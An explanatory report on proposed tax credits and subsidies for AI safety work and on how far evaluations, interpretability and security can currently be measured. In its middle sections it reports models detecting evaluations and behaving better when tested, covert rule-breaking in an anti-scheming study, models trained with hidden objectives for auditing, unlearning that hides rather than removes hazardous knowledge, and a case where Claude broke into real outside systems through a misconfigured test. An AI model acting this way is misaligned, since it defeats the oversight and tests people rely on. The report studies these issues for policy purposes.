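# Subsidizing AI safety practices before agreed measurement standards exist

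## Proposals to pay AI companies for safety work

AI safety subsidies are public payments or tax cuts that lower AI companies' cost of making their systems less dangerous. This work includes evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do), interpretability (research that explains a model's behavior from its internal workings) and secure infrastructure (systems that protect a trained model and the computers running it from theft or tampering). Governments have long subsidized ordinary research and development through the tax system, and since 2024 an advocacy group and a few American law professors have proposed something similar for AI safety. All of these proposals face the difficulty that there is no agreed way to measure how much a given piece of work improves safety.

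### A 25% credit

In March 2025 a US technology advocacy group drafted a 25% tax credit for AI companies and asked Congress to adopt it. The two-page draft, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, lists eight areas of research that would qualify:

- AI governance: oversight frameworks and ways of managing risk
- AI security: defenses against attacks and unauthorized access
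- AI safety: robustness and fail-safe mechanisms
- bias and fairness: finding and reducing discriminatory outcomes
- AI alignment: getting systems to act in line with human values
- transparency: interpretability and explanations of what a model does
- data privacy: methods that protect personal data
- human-AI collaboration: how people and AI systems work together

That is a broad category, which includes privacy engineering and studies of how people use AI products. These have obvious commercial uses, and a large developer would pay for much of both without the credit.

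To qualify for the credit under the group's proposal, a company must spend more on the eight areas than it did the year before, publish its findings with redactions where security requires them, and keep a public, up-to-date policy on how it handles risk. The draft calls this policy a Responsible Scaling Policy. Haykel calls it a Preparedness Framework in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's own explainer, and adds that it should contain if-then statements of what the developer will do if a model crosses a given danger threshold. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the credit. They could consult on definitions with the Federal Trade Commission and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for technical standards. The credit would expire after ten years, which would give companies time to plan around it and make Congress look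 at whether it worked.

None of these conditions measures safety. A published paper proves that somebody did research, and a public framework describes what a developer intends to do. Haykel argues that publication gives outsiders a straightforward way to judge whether the credit promotes meaningful work. This is partly right, since experts can read the papers, but the IRS would have to allow or refuse the claim long before the experts agreed. The framework condition looks even weaker. Haykel notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had working public frameworks, so three of the most likely claimants would have met it without doing anything new.

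### What the credit would be worth

Haykel illustrates the credit with an imaginary developer, Matrix, which has $1 billion of income before tax and $40 million of qualifying spending. The credit is a quarter of that spending, or $10 million. Haykel then mistakenly calls this $10 million the "tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income, confusing a tax credit with an exemption of income from tax.

A tax credit comes off the tax a company owes. A deduction only reduces the income on which the company pays tax, and an exemption does the same. With the US federal corporate rate at 21%, the difference for Matrix is almost fivefold:

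| | Taxable income | Tax owed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | $1,000 million | $210 million | none |
| $10 million of income exempt | $990 million | $207.9 million | $2.1 million |
| $10 million tax credit | $1,000 million | $200 million | $10 million |

Under the exemption, the advertised 25% is worth 5.25% of what Matrix spent. The group's original draft refers simply to a credit, so the exemption may be only a loose example, but a legislator would still have to choose between the two.

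Some proposals deliberately use a tax deduction instead of a credit. *Tax incentives for AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests letting companies deduct a safety researcher's salary and then deduct half of it again. At a 21% tax rate, the extra deduction on $1 million of salaries would save a company $105,000, while a 25% credit would save it $250,000.

Both forms help only a company that owes tax, so a developer running at a loss gets nothing that year from an ordinary credit. A refundable credit solves this by paying the company in cash for whatever part of the credit it cannot use. Haykel mentions that option in a footnote, along with credits that a loss-making developer could transfer or trade.

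The more of its tax bill a company has already erased through other breaks, the less it gains from a non-refundable credit for safety work. Faler (2026) reports in *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives* that corporate tax payments are falling even as profits soar, largely because the 2025 tax law gave generous breaks for investment in things like chips and data centers. State legislators have run into the same problem. Bloomberg Tax's *California Bill Seeks to Expand Business Tax Credit for Tech* (2026) describes an existing state credit that is lucrative but hard to use, and a bill to make it refundable so that startups in particular can benefit.

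The remaining term is the base amount, the level of spending above which a credit starts to pay. Suppose Matrix spent $30 million last year and $40 million this year. If last year's spending is the base amount, the 25% rate applies to the extra $10 million, for a credit of $2.5 million. (Haykel's example is much more generous, applying the rate to the whole $40 million once spending passes last year's level.) A base amount saves public money, but companies dislike it, and legislators trying to attract them sometimes drop it. The Hawaii Legislature's *SB 3213* (2026), for instance, would let firms claim all their qualified research costs, regardless of what they spent in earlier years.

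### Why companies might do too little

The case for paying AI companies to work on safety starts with the fact that they bear only part of the harm their models can cause. If a model helps an attacker shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss. The developer bears only what courts and customers later make it pay. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore spend less on safety than the public would like. Economists call an effect on others that a company leaves out of its decisions an externality. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, a 2025 draft by Eyal and Arbel, two law professors at the University of Alabama, calls the result a "social misalignment problem", in which developers keep the rewards of powerful models while society bears the harms.

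Safety research can also benefit a company's competitors. A lab that works out how to catch a model deceiving its users pays the full cost of the research, and once it publishes, its rivals can use the method for free. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, calls this the appropriability problem. A company that cannot keep the value of a discovery has less reason to look for it, and if safety is a selling point, it has a reason to keep the discovery secret. The 25% credit's publication requirement would spread the knowledge, which is much of what the public would be paying for, but it would also let competitors use the work. Even a true credit would leave the company paying three quarters of the cost.

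Competition gives AI developers a further reason to neglect safety. quevivasbien's *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a summary of economic modelling done with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, compares an AI race to a prisoner's dilemma in which every developer would prefer that all of them be careful, yet each gains by cutting corners while the others are careful. Supporters of a subsidy usually cite OpenAI, which in 2023 promised a fifth of its computing power to a new team working on the control of very advanced AI, then disbanded the team less than a year later. Arbel puts the team's actual share at 1% to 2%.

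How far spending falls short is harder to say. *Racing to Safety*, the 2026 law review article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel that grew out of the earlier draft, states that AI labs spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe. That ratio alone doesn't show a shortfall, since nobody knows what the right ratio would be. Companies also have selfish reasons to spend on safety. Arbel's favorite example is Volvo, which had no safety credit when it let the whole car industry use its three-point seat belt in 1959 and built a famous brand on safety.

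So a credit would pay for some work that was going to happen anyway. The public needs additional work, meaning safety work that a company would not have done without the subsidy. Suppose Matrix would have spent $36 million with no credit and spends $40 million with one. On Haykel's method of counting, a true credit costs the Treasury $10 million and produces $4 million of additional research, or $2.50 of public money for each extra dollar of work. If Matrix had planned to spend $40 million all along, the Treasury gets no additional research for its $10 million. The tax return is the same in both cases, so the IRS cannot use it to tell them apart.

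Relabelling is a separate problem, in which a company reports existing or unrelated spending under the subsidized heading. A team that trains a chatbot to follow instructions more faithfully is improving a product, but on a natural reading of the list above, it is also doing alignment research. An accountant could reclassify that team's salaries as safety spending, and the company would appear to be spending much more on safety than it did the year before, even if the engineers' work hadn't changed.

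### Credits for research, credits for buyers, and money back

In addition to a research credit, *Racing to Safety* proposes rewarding buyers of secure AI products and taking tax benefits back from developers who turn out to be unsafe. The recovered money would fund public safety work. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel hope tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making research on more powerful systems unprofitable. This matters to them because American policymakers see AI as a race with China and resist anything that slows only American companies.

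The 2025 draft is more specific about how the research incentive would work. Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron who reviewed the draft, explains that the incentive would be based on verifiable spending on work such as alignment research, interpretability, testing against hostile attacks and training staff in secure design. It could be a tax credit, a faster write-off or a direct subsidy. It is modeled on the tax credit for orphan drugs, which treat diseases too rare for sales to cover the cost of development.

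For buyers, the draft proposes a tax credit modeled on those for efficient appliances and electric cars. A person or business would get the credit for buying an AI system that meets safety standards, such as those of NIST or the International Organization for Standardization. Arbel later gave the example of a 10% credit per token, the unit of text by which AI companies charge. He likes this design partly because it would also apply to foreign developers. A Chinese or French company would have to earn the certificate too if it wanted its American customers to get the credit.

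Recapture means taking back a subsidy when the recipient turns out not to have met its conditions. Under the draft, a developer whose system caused a significant safety failure would have to repay tax benefits it had already received. The draft also adds tax surcharges for preventable risks, such as deploying a system that foreseeably harms critical infrastructure. The revenue would fund independent research and better safety benchmarks.

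### What a measurement standard would supply

A measurement standard is an agreed procedure that lets different assessors score the same safety property and get comparable results. Refrigerators have a similar standard for electricity use. Two laboratories that test the same model will report about the same figure, so an official deciding on a tax credit only needs to read the label. With an equivalent for AI, a government could pay for a result and let companies find the cheapest way to achieve it. It could also compare companies' claims and check after a few years whether the spending had improved safety.

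Arbel concedes that the field doesn't yet have agreed standards for measuring safety. He cites studies in which scores on safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a company can pass off ordinary progress as progress on safety.

The lack of a standard hurts some parts of the scheme much more than others. Officials running a research credit have to decide whether a cost counts as safety research, which is difficult but resembles what tax authorities already do with research claims. A credit for buyers needs a certificate, which is only as reliable as the test behind it. Recapture needs a standard most, because a company facing the loss of tens of millions of dollars will go to court, and the government will need a definition of an unsafe developer that a judge will accept.

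Narotzki reports that Eyal and Arbel admit the orphan drug credit had an advantage, because medicines have clear regulatory endpoints and safety research has none. But they argue that waiting for perfect tools would only favor the companies' work on more powerful systems. They propose starting with broad categories of spending that officials can verify, then refining those categories as the field matures. Arbel proposes a similar approach for certified products, starting with common-sense requirements and revising them every six or twelve months.

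This is a decent argument for the research credit, where a mistake wastes some money. It is less convincing for certificates, since buyers may take an early, crude certificate as proof that a product is safe. Narotzki's draft also acknowledges that the IRS may lack people who can judge technical claims, that companies will lobby for weak standards and look for loopholes, and that some may move to countries with laxer rules.

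In the modelling work with Trager and Emery-Xu, subsidies that companies could use only for safety research did some good, but subsidies that depended on certified safety could do significantly more, both for safety and for each dollar spent. A developer receives the second kind only if an auditor confirms that its plans will reach a set level of safety. The auditor would need agreed standards for measuring safety, which do not yet exist.

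### Rewards where mandates lack support

Arbel's *Catalytic Regulation*, published in April 2026, makes the political case for incentives. He uses the title phrase for rewards that steer companies toward safety, in contrast to the mandates and penalties of ordinary regulation. Washington had little interest in mandates, he wrote, and senators could support a tax credit without voting to restrict American companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation had taken the same approach a year earlier, when it lobbied Republicans to include its tax credit in that year's big budget bill. Axios judged at the time that lawmakers would accept financial incentives more readily because Republicans had virtually no interest in new rules for AI.

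Arbel argues that a safety credit could change how AI companies allocate resources, even though rich companies hardly need the money. The drug companies that used the orphan drug credit weren't poor either, but he thinks it changed where they put the next dollar, and that a safety credit could do the same when a research director decides who gets the next team of engineers or cluster of chips. He also expects rewards to help establish later rules, since practices that spread under a subsidy can become the "reasonable care" that courts look for in negligence cases. His package also includes government purchasing and public honors, and he thinks a modest subsidy would give labs little reason to cheat.

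Arbel goes too far in claiming that such measures have little downside. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen et al., 2023) presents a model in which subsidizing computing power for a developer only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals can often do harm. The developer may grow less careful once it has the subsidy, or its rivals may take more risks to keep up. Arbel does not propose subsidizing computing power, so the model counts more against careless subsidies than against his, but it still shows that a subsidy can make a race more dangerous.

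The political premise has also become dated since April. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports for the most advanced AI models (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Where a state already requires a public safety framework, giving companies a credit for having one pays for no additional work.

The federal picture is more mixed. In September 2026 the White House and leading AI companies agreed a safety pact that carries no penalties and leaves the companies to police themselves, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026). That month *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported growing Senate support for a bipartisan safety bill, but two weeks later *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) found lawmakers far from agreement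 on what to do. Voters seem less divided. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. Arbel's description still fits federal law reasonably well, but anyone drafting a credit now should allow for the chance that Congress will soon require some of what the credit would pay for.

### No credit in force

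No government appears to have enacted a tax credit for AI safety work as of early December 2026. Congress passed its 2025 tax law without the proposed 25% credit. In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened a public question on whether the United States or Britain would give tax incentives before 2029 to companies whose AI models pass an independent security audit. The Initiative noted that no such legislation had got past the proposal stage.

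American tax proposals on AI have since had other aims. In February, Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026) covered a bill that offers a tax break for training workers in AI. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reported that in August, Democratic staff of the Senate Finance Committee suggested ending data centers' federal tax incentives.

South Korea comes closest to subsidizing AI safety work. Its finance ministry's July 2025 plan, reprinted in Samil PwC's *2025년 세제개편안* (2025), added AI to the "national strategic technologies" that earn an enhanced research tax credit. The rate is 30% to 40% for large and mid-sized companies and 40% to 50% for small ones. The plan lists five kinds of AI research: generative AI, AI agents, better training and inference, energy-efficient computing, and "human-centered AI". The last might include some safety research, but a company would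 earn the same rate for building a more capable agent.

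## What can be measured in evaluations, interpretability and security today

An official who wants to know what a subsidy bought can ask an outside assessor four questions about a company's safety work: what it cost, whether the company did it, what it produced, and how much it reduced the risk of harm. If a company claims a credit for testing whether its new model would help somebody build a biological weapon, the assessor can check the cost against payroll records and computing bills, and use logs to confirm that the tests ran. A second team can rerun the tests and see whether it gets similar scores. But nobody knows how much less likely an attack has become. The reduction in risk is also unknown for interpretability and security work, though security work gives an assessor much more to check on the first three questions.

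### Evaluations and the safetywashing problem

Most evaluations use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Because benchmarks produce numbers, they look like the obvious thing to subsidize. The best-known evidence for Arbel's worry about such scores is in *Safetywashing* (2024), where Richard Ren and colleagues examined how closely safety benchmarks track general capability.

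Researchers collected the scores of dozens of language models on common tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to reduce each model's results to one capability score, which accounted for roughly three quarters of the differences between models. For each of well over a dozen safety benchmarks, they then computed the correlation between the models' ranking on that benchmark and their ranking by capability. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

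Model capability had a correlation of roughly 0.8 with scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and about the same with scores on ETHICS, which tests moral judgment. A company could raise its score on either test just by training a bigger model. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as less safe because they knew more. Scores on tests of bias and of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts crafted to get around a model's refusals) correlated much less with capability.

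Those models are long obsolete, but an official could still run the same check on any proposed measure before tying a subsidy to it. A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, since a model that repeats fewer myths is better in that respect, whatever caused the improvement. But the improvement would have happened without the subsidy, so the money would have paid for no additional work.

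Many benchmarks have more basic faults. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences to check whether each measured the property it was named after. Only 16% used any statistical test or estimate of uncertainty when comparing models. Without one, nobody can tell whether a two-point lead reflects a safer model or chance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025), which the state's governor had requested, cited the "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation" as a reason to draw on many kinds of evidence when making policy.

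Even the better-developed measures would be awkward to base payments on. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models and assesses their risks, publishes an estimate of capability called the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long humans take, that a model can complete in about half of its attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it with the uncertainty in the human times included. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. A government could reasonably use this measure to follow a trend, but paying companies for keeping their models'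 horizons under eight hours would be risky.

Testers are also running short of hard tasks. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but based this view partly on past trends and some extra information from Anthropic.

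### Models that recognize tests

A model may behave well in an evaluation because it has detected that it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues tested whether models can detect this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human comparison group.

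OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research found that a model's awareness that it is being tested affects results. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), they trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from its user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also remarked more often that it was probably being tested, and they found that these remarks made covert actions less likely. Some unknown part of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model is deployed.

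Outside reviewers now treat evaluation awareness as a main weakness of company safety claims. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about Anthropic's tests for misalignment, meaning a tendency to pursue goals the developers did not intend. METR thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and it knew of some minor misbehavior that the tests had missed. It also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. It is sensible to rely on that evidence, but a government deciding on a payment before release would not have it.

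### METR's October 2026 review

Without a standard, a government could ask experts for their opinion. METR's work on Anthropic in autumn 2026 is a fair indication of what they would provide.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The argument has eight main claims, and for most of them Anthropic states its confidence in words. For instance, it considers the models "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities and considers severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone unnoticed "very unlikely". One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

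*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gives METR's best guess that the risk was low as of July, as Anthropic had claimed. METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

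The reviewers accepted that the risk was low, but they least trusted the part of the argument that safety work is supposed to supply. They might well have reached a different verdict if the models had been more capable and the safety work had been the same. A payment for "low assessed risk" would therefore have rewarded Anthropic largely for the limits of its models' capabilities at the time.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions, but a public assessor couldn't work under those conditions.

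Two weeks later METR published work based on much deeper access, about whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but the added access did not lead the two to agree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cannot settle the matter for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway.

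In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that talk of verification is premature. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on them. She finds companies' claims about this risk too vague to prove or disprove. For now, she wants outside investigators to publish far more concrete evidence, in enough detail that other scientists can form their own view and judge the investigators too.

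Most of the work an assessor can verify today seems to be the production of evidence. The assessor can confirm that a company gave outsiders access and let them publish what they found. METR has already done assessments across companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk from AI agents working inside those companies.

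Spending is a poor measure of how much evaluation took place. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. It used scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, all supplied by Anthropic, and ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. A credit based on fees to outside evaluators would have been zero, while one based on the cost of all 212 benchmarks would have subsidized much ordinary product testing, because developers measure their models' coding and reasoning regardless of safety concerns.

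### Interpretability and the dispute over its basic unit

Interpretability research has no equivalent of the benchmark score, and researchers disagree about what to count. A neuron is a small component of a network that takes in numbers and outputs one number. Neurons are the obvious unit to count, but early researchers found some that seemed to do several unrelated jobs. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Much of the field therefore switched from neurons to features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons. Researchers extract features by training a second model, typically a sparse autoencoder, on the first model's activity.

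In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of the evidence for superposition and now thinks he misread it. He estimates that in one open model, Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

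By comparison, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023, on its most generous measure. If a government had been paying companies that year for each percentage point of neurons explained, it would now owe a very large sum. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and more modern models. He also grants that the number depends on how weak an activation researchers count and on what they view as a single thing. He considers it a rough guide and warns against optimizing it directly.

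Whether a neuron counts as interpretable can depend heavily on the definition used. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published in November through Anthropic's fellowship program, examines what each neuron adds to a model's output, whereas earlier research mostly examined what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. The two inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John". An assessor would therefore mark it as uninterpretable if judging by inputs, but pass it if judging by outputs. By the paper's measure, a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

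Two papers support parts of this view. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons were as sparse a basis as the learned features that had replaced them, meaning that an explanation needed no more neurons than features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

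That result came from a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% loss in 23 open models and counted how many neurons each one needed. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the largest model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest (21.5% compared with 37.9%), but about twenty times as many neurons for each token. A company could therefore use the same experiment to claim that larger models are tidier or that they are less tidy, depending on which paid better. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that nobody outside the labs knows whether the Goodfire techniques work on models with unpublished designs, though he expects that some of them would. A subsidy would mostly concern those models.

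Interpretability produces some results that an assessor can check. Tigges and colleagues wrote short descriptions of neurons and gave them to a separate model, which could then tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a given passage, as opposed to random text. Anyone with the model and the descriptions can repeat that test. A more practical test is to hide a flaw in a model and see whether researchers find it. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret goal and gave it to four teams who didn't know what the goal was. Three teams found it, and the fourth, which did not, had only ordinary access to the model, without its internals or training data.

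When researchers plant a flaw in a network and ask a team to find it, the assessor knows the right answer. This makes the result much easier to score than a claim to understand some share of a network. But a team that finds planted flaws may do worse on one that arose by accident, and the assessor has no list of accidental flaws to check the team's findings against.

Interpretability can also reveal when another safety measure has failed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied "unlearning", in which developers train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, in this case how to carry out cyberattacks. The trained models scored lower on the standard test, so a subsidy based on that test would have paid out. But most of the methods they studied appear to have hidden the knowledge without removing it, so an attacker might recover it.

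A company can document what it pays its interpretability researchers and how much computing they use. But product work is as easy to relabel as interpretability research as it is to relabel as alignment research, because tracing a wrong answer to its cause inside a model also helps to fix the product.

### Secure infrastructure

Security is the easiest of the three to check because much of it consists of definite facts about a system, such as whether staff need a hardware key to log in. An assessor can find out which employees can copy a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and that a thief would want) and can try to copy them without permission.

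Assessors also have existing catalogues to work from. NIST's Special Publication 800-53, the main catalogue for US government systems, contains more than a thousand controls and refinements of controls. A companion volume tells assessors what documents to examine, whom to interview and what to test for each one. The international standard ISO/IEC 27001 has 93 controls in its current edition, and accredited auditors certify companies against it. These are close to a measurement standard for individual controls, since two competent auditors who look at the same login system should agree about it. (Whether companies with more controls actually suffer fewer break-ins is a harder question, even in ordinary cybersecurity.)

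General catalogues were not written with AI models in mind. The best-known attempt to fill the gap is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and steal its weights, and proposed five security levels according to who the defenses should be able to stop:

| Level | Attacker the system should probably stop |
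|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs |
| SL2 | professionals making an opportunistic attempt |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | the same agencies' highest-priority operations |

"Securing AI Model Weights" lists the measures a developer would need for each security level (SL). An assessor can go down the list for SL3 and identify what is missing, which is far more than anybody can do for "aligned" or "interpretable". Whether the measures would stop the intended attacker is still a judgment. Nobody has tested SL4 defenses against enough real attacks by intelligence agencies to know how often they would hold, and a system with no known thefts may have been lucky or may have been robbed without anyone noticing. Penetration tests, in which hired hackers try to break in, help somewhat. They can prove that a defense fails, but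 not that it would hold against a better team.

A checklist can also give credit for a control that exists only on paper. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude broke into other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the open internet. An auditor who only read the test's description would have recorded the network as isolated, while trying to load a web page from inside the test environment would have revealed the connection.

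Logs are good evidence of activity only if the assessor knows they are complete. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. It found a fourth only after noticing, while assembling records for METR, that its search had missed a set of transcripts. It then expanded the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The RAND levels concern theft of the weights, so they would not have prevented these incidents. A model that already runs inside the company and does something nobody authorized is a different problem, which needs monitoring and containment. An assessment limited to the developer's own buildings also leaves out its partners. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March, and in May tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. It believes they got no sensitive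 information in either case, but it considered both near misses. Any scheme that sends outside assessors into AI companies will have to check the assessors' security too.

Security spending is easy to document for items such as hardware keys and a separate secure data center, but harder for general security staff, because they protect the payroll system as well as the model weights.

### Formal standards in late 2026

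Formal standards bodies have worked mostly on how organizations manage AI, and much less on how to score a model. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and describes how to identify and handle risks without setting pass marks. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2. This is closer to what a subsidy would need because it covers how to choose, run and report a benchmark, so two laboratories that followed it would be more likely to get comparable numbers. It does not set a score that counts as safe. In August 2025, NIST also began adapting its 800-53 security controls to AI systems.

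In December 2023, ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems that auditors can certify companies against. Another standard, published in July 2025, set requirements for the auditors. Certification means that a company has policies, assigns responsibilities and reviews its risks, but certified companies can still differ greatly in how dangerous their models are. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified, so a subsidy for certification would have paid it for something it did anyway.

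Europe has tried to go further but has run late. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards supporting the EU's AI Act by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In October 2025 the first of the standards, on quality management, opened for public comment, and the two bodies adopted emergency measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the main standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A few weeks later the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, citing the missing standards as a reason.

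Those standards would not fill the gap for a safety subsidy even if they all arrived tomorrow. They deal with high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. For the most advanced general-purpose models, the EU relies for now on a voluntary code of practice, which it published in July 2025 and which largely leaves developers to choose their own evaluations. The pace is a problem in itself. METR assessed Mythos 5 in June 2026 and its successor in September, so a standard that takes three years to write has to remain useful for models that nobody has yet designed. Governments can pay for better measures directly, and some do, but a subsidy that started now would have to work with roughly the following:

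| | Money spent | Activity done | Result produced | Risk reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluations** | Mostly. Fees and computing bills are clear, but safety tests overlap with product tests | Yes, if the assessor sees complete logs | Partly. Others can rerun a benchmark, but scores may reflect capability or awareness of the test | No. Experts can give an opinion, and may disagree |
| **Interpretability** | Partly. Salaries are clear, but their purpose often isn't | Yes, from papers, code and experiments | Partly. Others can repeat a prediction or a search for planted flaws, but there is no common score | No |
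| **Secure infrastructure** | Mostly. Dedicated equipment is clear, general security staff less so | Yes, by inspecting and testing controls | Mostly for single controls, less so for the whole system | Roughly. A level names the attacker a system should stop, without reliable odds |

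## Deciding whether to subsidize now or wait

A government that starts paying today will mostly be paying for costs and activities. It could wait for a measurement standard instead. American officials faced a similar choice in 2013, when they declined to recommend tax incentives for cybersecurity. The case for paying now rests on five claims:

- companies do too little safety work if left alone
- a subsidy would make them do more
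- enough of the work they claim for would be real
- the government would learn something by starting early
- waiting would cost more than the mistakes

The case could survive without the claim about learning, but it needs the other four.

### Which companies do too little

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, roughly estimates the harm that AI developers ignore. In the model, three labs race to build AI that surpasses the best human experts. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, but a lab deciding whether to speed up considers only its own loss and its better chance of winning the market. In the main scenario, the cut in danger that a racing lab would require before accepting a month's delay is 33 times what the three labs would require if they decided together. That scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. At 25%, the ratio is about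 7. Neither ratio includes the additional losses to everyone outside the labs. The model varies speed and holds safety effort fixed, but the same reasoning should apply to any precaution that slows a lab down.

Other companies may already invest plenty in safety without a subsidy. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells language model access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad advice, the agency loses customers or pays a fine. Competition generally pushes these businesses to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. With three or more businesses selling similar enough products, they can invest more than would maximize the combined gains of companies and consumers, though that measure leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents.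 The provider may still invest too little, because its fees don't capture the full value of its safety work to the businesses.

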